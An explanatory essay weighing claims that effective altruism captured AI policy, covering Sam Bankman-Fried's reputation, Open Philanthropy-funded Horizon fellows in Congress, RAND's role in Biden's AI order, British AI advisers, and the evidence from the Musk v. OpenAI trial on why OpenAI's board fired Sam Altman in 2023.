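In *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, published in the Washington Post six days after the bankruptcy, Tiku (2022) argued that Bankman-Fried's image as a frugal philanthropist often protected him from the questions reporters would normally ask someone who got rich quickly in an unregulated offshore business. Profiles invariably mentioned his Toyota Corolla and his plan to give away billions. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which had invested heavily in FTX, commissioned a profile that described how much of Alameda's profit went to the movement's charities. When Bankman-Fried appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host laughed off the idea that his pledge might be insincere. Bankman-Fried, who lived in an oceanfront penthouse in the Bahamas, admitted to liking "nice apartments".

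MacAskill came close to accepting this charge. According to Beaty and Gamboa, he wrote that some of the goodwill towards FTX had come from its association with his ideas, and added: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." There is strong evidence that Bankman-Fried's reputation helped him, but it is harder to say how much, because professional investors also liked his growth figures.

The charge that Bankman-Fried's philanthropy was a smokescreen is hard to reconcile fully with the ends-and-means charge. If he stole because he sincerely believed in maximising the good, his philanthropy was not just a smokescreen. UnHerd noticed this problem early and found the smokescreen theory too simple. Bankman-Fried encouraged that theory when he told a Vox journalist that he had needed to seem ethical because "It's what reputations are made of", and mocked the "dumb game" of saying the right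 things. But Tiku thought he might have been trying to protect the movement by disowning it, and Ellison, testifying a year later, described a man who took utilitarianism seriously in private.

The philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein use the same facts to argue, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, that the movement had built a culture that invited "capture by the rich". Donors can always withdraw their money, so a charity that depends on billionaires will tend to find reasons to fund what billionaires find exciting. They point out that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to research on the risks of advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* similarly complains that the movement avoided causes likely to offend billionaires.

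In this account, rich men capture effective altruism, which is the reverse of the claim that effective altruism has captured AI. Both could be true, but evidence that a donor used the movement to improve his image does not show that the movement controlled anyone else.

### Political influence

Carla Zoe Cremer knew the movement from inside, having been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 she and Kemp wrote a paper criticising how narrow the study of existential risk had become. In May 2022 she said on a podcast that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power", a remark she recalled in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). After the collapse she told Tiku that effective altruists were in journalism, universities and big technology companies, and that they were "coordinating around this idea of being value-aligned". She thought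 the movement was gathering power first and would work out what to do with it later, which she considered the more dangerous order.

Cremer's criticism includes the shared ideology and coordination that the capture narrative depends on. But critics who say that effective altruists have captured AI policy usually credit them with a definite plan, whereas Cremer complained that they had not decided what they wanted.

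The sociologist Matteo Tiratelli (2023) made the charge about political influence most directly in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, published in April by the left-wing outlet Novara Media. He found that a new group called Labour for the Long Term had given Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group denied any alignment with effective altruism and would not name its donors. A parliamentary group on future generations had received £242,000 from donors including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A source in the Cabinet Office described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres close to the movement.

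These facts about access are true, and the group's refusal to name its donors is a fair reason for suspicion. The evidence that any of this changed policy is much weaker. Tiratelli notes that Dominic Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser, called himself an advocate of the movement in 2016, and that Boris Johnson was rumoured to have read one of its books. He does not identify a government decision that the donors brought about. He also does not want the left to reject the movement. He has given away a tenth of his income since 2014, and his main objection is that effective altruists keep choosing market-friendly policies, such as looser planning rules for housing.

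Novara also had to correct the article two weeks later. The first version claimed that several of the movement's leaders knew of the fraud and that Bankman-Fried had called effective altruism a cover for it. TIME had reported only that leaders heard warnings about unethical and negligent behaviour, and Bankman-Fried had told Vox that "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. Both mistakes made the movement look more conspiratorial than the evidence supported.

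Tiratelli's charge, unlike those about Bankman-Fried's philosophy and reputation, does not depend on Bankman-Fried. Other donors, the advisers and the research centres were all still active after he had gone. A reporter could apply the same method to AI in Washington just by looking up who was paying whom.

### "The movement of Sam Bankman-Fried"

The analyst Samo Burja predicted that the collapse would damage the movement's moral authority and intellectual legitimacy, on which he thought its political power rested, more than its finances. He expected it to survive the loss of FTX's grants and, at worst, to be no poorer than in 2019. peterhartree (2022), in *Samo Burja*, shared Burja's essay on the movement's forum and called it the best analysis so far. One reader objected that a scandal involving a prominent Democrat does not make the party's positions on abortion or guns any less sound.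 The same is true of the movement's ideas, but Burja was writing about whether people would defer to those who held them.

Burja was right about the money, since Open Philanthropy later spent far more on AI than Bankman-Fried had. He also expected the scandal to fade from public discussion within a few months, but journalists kept using Bankman-Fried to explain what effective altruism was.

Writers had also introduced effective altruism through Sam Bankman-Fried before the collapse. The Economist opened its article on the Oregon race with his Corolla and the beanbag he slept on. He was a convenient way to introduce an obscure philosophy, and this introduction made it look generous at the time but suspect after November 2022. That December, the New York Times covered the funding of AI safety by adding up what he and his colleagues had spent on it. In April 2023, Tiratelli recounted his rise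 and arrest before discussing Westminster and the British institutes that study threats such as AI. In October 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial, Politico reported on AI policy fellows in Congress and described effective altruism as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

The description was accurate, and Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's best-known members, but mentioning him invited readers to connect the fellows with a fraud. Their funding came from Open Philanthropy, and so mainly from Moskovitz, who had publicly condemned Bankman-Fried within days of the bankruptcy.

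## What did reporters find about the movement's money and staff in government?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Politico article that introduced effective altruism by way of Bankman-Fried, was one of a series. Brendan Bordelon, who reports on the technology industry's lobbying in Washington, published it on 13 October 2023. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Later articles covered the RAND Corporation's part in President Biden's AI order and congressional fellows whom Google and Microsoft helped fund.

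### The Horizon fellows

Horizon recruits people who understand AI or biotechnology but usually have no policy experience, and helps them find a job in or near government. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described the process in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

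Horizon fellows worked in Senate offices with influence over AI law. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, run the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists other placements from Bordelon's article: the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Fellows also worked at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy.

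The arrangement was legal. Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, still thought it was improper. He told Politico that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their funders have an interest. In his view, the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, which he called a conflict of interest.

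Open Philanthropy had both started and funded the fellowship. It gave almost $3 million to support the class of 2022, and Zwetsloot ran that first round at Open Philanthropy because he did not yet have his own nonprofit. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

### Who directed the fellows, and who stood to gain?

Bordelon had established who funded the fellows and where they worked, and Open Philanthropy's concern about long-term AI risk was already public. His article also encouraged readers to conclude that Open Philanthropy steered the fellows, that it did so quietly, and that AI companies would benefit.

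Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that it had any say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows. Zwetsloot said the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. The fellow and the host office decide what the fellow works on. Some fellows had nothing to do with AI legislation, including one who helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests.

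Nobody has published an instruction from Open Philanthropy to a fellow, so the denials have not been disproved. But a funder does not need to give instructions if it picks the right organisation. Zwetsloot had helped to launch the Georgetown think tank and had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor before Open Philanthropy backed his fellowship. Applicants also select themselves, and the effective altruism movement's opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", which probably attracts more people who already worry about them. Horizon can be sincere about not telling fellows what to think and still send Congress a group that worries about extinction more than a random sample of AI experts would.

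The evidence of secrecy is weaker, at least for 2023. Horizon published its fellows' names and placements, and Bordelon found the OpenAI job of Blumenthal's fellow in a biography on Horizon's website. Horizon's later finances are less transparent. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. The largest grant, $11.8 million, came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for wealthy donors and pass it on at their request. The filings do not identify those donors, so the original source of nearly half the recorded money is not public. That is a fair complaint against an organisation that pays people to work in government.

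Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the attention to extinction was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", in which AI was already eroding privacy, spreading misinformation and weakening copyright. She expected this focus to produce bad policy, such as the licensing plan that Blumenthal was developing with Senator Josh Hawley. Only some companies could afford to comply with a licensing system, she said, so it would entrench the biggest ones.

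This is regulatory capture in Stigler's sense. Open Philanthropy had also given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But no reporter has linked the fellows to the plan. Sam Altman had publicly asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, at a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so Blumenthal did not need a Horizon fellow to hear of the idea. The fellow may still have helped to develop it. Congress never passed the plan.

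### Advisers to the British government

Politico had already published a similar story about the British government. On 14 September 2023, in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, Laurie Clarke reported that people and groups close to effective altruism had influenced the prime minister's change of course on AI. In March his government had proposed light regulation and no new regulator. By the summer it was preparing an international summit on AI safety and had set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI.

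The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had a stake in Anthropic and had warned that spring against a race to "God-like AI". One of its advisers, Paul Christiano, was a former OpenAI researcher whose research centre had received money from Open Philanthropy. Other advisers, including the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had no such connection.

These advisers had more authority than a congressional fellow, but ministers had appointed them openly. Their influence is also hard to separate from that of the companies, because Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The government held its summit in November and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute for testing AI models. The advisers helped change what the government paid attention to and where it spent money, but it did not pass an AI law, and the companies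 remained as free as before.

### RAND and President Biden's order

In mid-December 2023 Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the American government, had helped to write the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. Part of it required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) links RAND's role to its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Liberty Nation puts at $15 million that year.

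RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was close to the movement. He had founded the Georgetown think tank and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Shortly before Biden signed the order, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

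The fullest public version of the case against RAND is a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee that published it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that a senior RAND scientist and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. RAND's spokesman had said only that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND was running an "influence operation" because it recommended provisions first, and that helping officials write down their own priorities would have been technical assistance.

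This is much better evidence of influence than the placement of the Horizon fellows, because it concerns a particular decision and includes written drafts. But it doesn't show how much difference RAND made, because the White House already wanted something similar. In July it had persuaded seven AI companies to promise safety tests and to share information about risks. The reporting rules also did little to help the leading AI companies. They applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold above almost everything then in use, so they burdened the richest developers and left small ones alone, whereas a licence requirement is harder on small developers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

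Congress also took an interest in RAND's connections. On 26 December 2023 Bordelon reported that members of Congress had warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was responsible for much of the order's safety work, about a planned AI research grant to RAND. A later bill from the Senate Commerce Committee included a section on "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows", but the bill did not become law.

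### How the wording hardened

Bordelon's first headline already overstated his findings, since a dozen or so fellows cannot take over Washington. The article itself was more careful. It described a foundation that paid salaries through a nonprofit it had "effectively created", and it included the foundation's denials.

Four days later, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". She also presented the fellowship as a case of "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside. She did not include Levine's reply.

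The New American, a magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, included his reply but changed other parts of Politico's story. Its article begins by saying that "deep-pocketed companies" pay to spread fear of AI and want policies "favorable to their bottom line", whereas Politico reported that the payments came from a foundation. The magazine describes the fellows as "strategically placed", although fellows and offices chose each other. It presents Raji's remark about a caricature as a comment on Open Philanthropy's "obsession with sensationalist fearmongering", which is the magazine's phrase, not hers. The article ends by accusing Open Philanthropy of following "the authoritarian playbook".

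Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022, which The New American misreports as $5.2 billion. By late 2025, Open Philanthropy had reported helping Moskovitz and Tuna give away less than that to all causes combined.

The stronger version of the claim reached an official document in Cruz's letter, which cites Bordelon in six footnotes. One of those footnotes is for the statement that Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had itself given money to OpenAI. Cruz also told Matheny that he was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had left it nine months earlier to avoid a conflict with his work at RAND. The letter then presents the affair as part of a Biden administration effort to use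 AI rules to censor conservatives, a claim that is absent from Bordelon's reporting on Horizon.

At each step, the story made a funder with opinions sound more like a company with a product. Readers already know why a company might want to influence the law, so this made the story easier to believe. It also removed the most unusual detail, that the donors seemed to be worried about AI rather than selling it.

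### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Bordelon also investigated the companies, and on 3 December 2023 he reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had recruited six congressional fellows to work on AI, with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of the six worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who were among the senators closest to Schumer's inquiry and were also getting free help from Horizon fellows.

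The association disclosed which companies had contributed. Horizon disclosed its funding from Open Philanthropy, but much of its later money came through the donor funds described above.

In 2023 Horizon had roughly twice as many fellows as the association's special AI group. But fellowships were only a small part of what the companies spent on influence. By Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The comparison has since become less lopsided for the AI developers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Horizon received an average of about $10 million a year between 2022 and 2024. Meta alone spent $26 million. Spending on lobbying and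 spending on fellowships aren't directly comparable, because lobbyists ask for particular votes.

Companies have other ways to reach the same staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies were asking Congress to override state AI laws. The guests included aides to the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

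The funders differed more in their aims than in their methods. Microsoft and Google sell AI, and a strict law could cost them money. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risks seriously, and would have wanted this even if no AI company had gained. Some people will find the second motive more respectable, but Stretton's rule that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest would have barred both groups of fellows from the offices where they worked.

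The two kinds of programme also share money. Horizon has given $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and $240,000 to TechCongress, another congressional fellowship, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. If fellows were sorted by who funded them, some would belong to both the movement's group and the industry's.

### Horizon in 2025 and 2026

When the Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in late 2025, suspicion had shifted from licences to export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limiting sales of these chips to China. The Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government.

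The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

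The evidence goes no further than that silence. Banks is a China hawk and had his own reasons for wanting the bill, as did many Republicans who never had a Horizon fellow. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. The case also does not fit the earlier charge that the fellows serve the AI industry. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and the Washington Examiner itself notes that Sam Altman had argued American firms did not lack high-end chips.

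The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Someone close to Horizon told the reporter that the fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI or against heavy regulation. This makes a common plan less likely, though it does not rule out influence.

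Horizon has grown considerably since Bordelon wrote about it. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*. TechCongress placed 15 in 2026, according to its announcement *Where They're Serving*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises $130,000 for ordinary fellows in Horizon's next class and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellows, who may lead teams and advise senior officials. Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy jobs, some of them at the State Department and the Department of War. Any lasting influence the fellowship has probably comes more from these careers than from what a fellow does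 in one year.

Horizon has also moved closer to the right and to the executive branch. In 2026 it ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that past workshop participants have joined that fellowship. In July 2026, two months before the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, Horizon was recruiting experienced people to work on AI security in the administration's offices. Opportunity Desk carried the advert, which promised placements as soon as possible because the government was short of experts.

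That shortage is the main reason offices accept fellows whom someone else pays. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in which the charity evaluator Founders Pledge argues for donating to Horizon, illustrates it by quoting Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that the government needed its own permanent experts. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, could find no member of the House who directly employed anyone to work only on AI, though Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such staffer.

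## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman, and did effective altruism play a part?

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's first article on the Horizon fellows, OpenAI announced that its board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Within five days they agreed to take him back.

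People have explained the firing in three ways. The directors may have stopped believing what Altman told them. They may have thought he was developing AI unsafely. Or the directors with ties to effective altruism may have acted on the movement's behalf.

Much more evidence is public now than in 2023. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. Most of the people involved in the firing testified under oath in the case, which a jury in Oakland, California, heard in the spring of 2026. The witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and several had a reputation or a lot of money at stake, so their testimony is most useful where it matches documents from the time.

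### The directors and their power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no vote on the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said that directors choose the chief executive, judge his work, and may properly dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion".

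The directors therefore needed only a majority of the six-member board to fire Altman. They did not have to prove misconduct or get staff or investors to agree.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Ties to effective altruism | Voted to fire Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | None known | No |
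| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | None known, though he co-led research on controlling superhuman AI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | None known, apart from a seat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, the Georgetown centre's main funder | Yes |
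| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Yes |

Toner and McCauley had two of the board's six votes, so they could not have fired Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, who also needed their votes.

### The seat that came with $30 million

Effective altruism's connection with OpenAI's board goes back to 2017. After OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a general support grant of $10 million a year for three years. Under the proposal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

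Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because it wanted to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

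This was plainly an attempt to gain influence over an AI developer, but Open Philanthropy didn't hide it. It also disclosed Karnofsky's conflict of interest. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, who were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky's achievements on the board are much harder to establish. After Musk left in 2018, OpenAI listed only Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman as directors, so Karnofsky had a quarter of the votes. But if Open Philanthropy had wanted to keep OpenAI a cautious research laboratory, it failed. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI created its commercial arm and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft, and the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

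Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, joined it later that year. The three-year grant had ended by then, and its published terms gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose a successor. Brockman publicly welcomed Toner for her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. At that time, OpenAI's own leaders wanted directors who worried about such risks.

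### Sutskever's memo

The case against Altman came largely from two senior executives, Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. Neither had known ties to effective altruism.

Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. The published *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers only about thirty of the deposition's more than 350 pages, so the rest could alter this account. In the published pages, Sutskever agrees that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejects the word "planning", because removing Altman was not feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons.

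Sutskever's deposition indicates that he spent a year thinking about removing Altman, but put the memo together only after talking to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes this sound like a year-long investigation, which the deposition doesn't support.

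The memo was 52 pages long. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

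Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever also relied on her for events he had not seen. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know if anyone had done so. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

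The memo is therefore weak evidence of what Altman did but much better evidence of why the directors fired him, because they could act on an accusation even if it was inaccurate. Most of the complaints in the published pages are about management, such as the complaint that Altman told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

One of Sutskever's complaints about Altman is hard to reconcile with a plot to help Anthropic. While Dario Amodei was still at OpenAI, he had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever told the lawyers that the conditions seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

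Murati also described a problem of management and trust. In recorded testimony, she said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. She had complained to him in writing as early as September 2022 about "constant panic" and shifting priorities, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She said her concerns were "completely management related".

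But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She also criticised how passive Murati became once Altman was gone, saying Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

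### What the directors had seen for themselves

The independent directors already had their own complaints. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, citing concerns about Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns".

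Some of these had little to do with AI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's account of how the directors learned that Altman had a financial stake in OpenAI's start-up fund. Guests at a dinner had asked D'Angelo about the fund's conflicts of interest, and he emailed the board to find out how it worked. Altman had not told the board about his stake, and he counted as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

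Toner also testified that Altman had proposed a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

D'Angelo had a personal reason to distrust Altman. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, as Quora offered a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if the director was closely involved with a company that trained advanced models to compete with OpenAI's, and Quora did not train such models. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. This is her interpretation, but it could explain his vote without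 effective altruism.

Altman denies that he was dishonest. He told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* also quotes him as saying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

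### How much of it was about safety?

In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer went through six incidents, and she agreed that each had added to the directors' concerns. As the lawyer described them:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that a safety panel had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the panel's review.
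- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department as having told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review.

Four of the six concern safety. But five of the six involve something Altman allegedly misreported or failed to report, and a board can object to that without thinking the product was dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model in India did not pose a huge risk. She was concerned with whether people followed the safety process reliably, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley told the court that the directors could not be confident of making informed decisions with the information they received.

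The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is second-hand. McCauley said that the directors had seen screenshots, and Sutskever's screenshots of the incident all came from Murati. Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented, and he didn't know whether the panel had eventually reviewed the model.

The evidence on ChatGPT is much better. Toner testified that she found out about the release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She had said the same publicly in May 2024. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, also told the jury that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's.

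OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate Altman's firing. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", how fast OpenAI was developing AI, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. It also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

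This summary warrants caution because OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had said he had known Altman for a very long time. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. The main finding also agrees with the sworn testimony of Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats and had little reason to protect OpenAI.

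WilmerHale's finding and McCauley's list are compatible if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews, rather than to the products themselves. But their views on AI risk probably made them less willing to tolerate this, since someone who thinks a technology could be catastrophic will want an honest person in charge of it. A board that thought of AI as ordinary software might have put up with Altman for longer. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was really supervising the company, just when she expected AI safety to matter much more. During the weekend after the firing, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Murati was summarizing other people's views, but her text fits this explanation.

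The trial did not settle which witnesses were right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Jurors also did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its duties, and they were not asked whether the board was right to fire Altman.

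### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI credible. They praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted the delay with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Sutskever found the paper strange for an OpenAI director to publish, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

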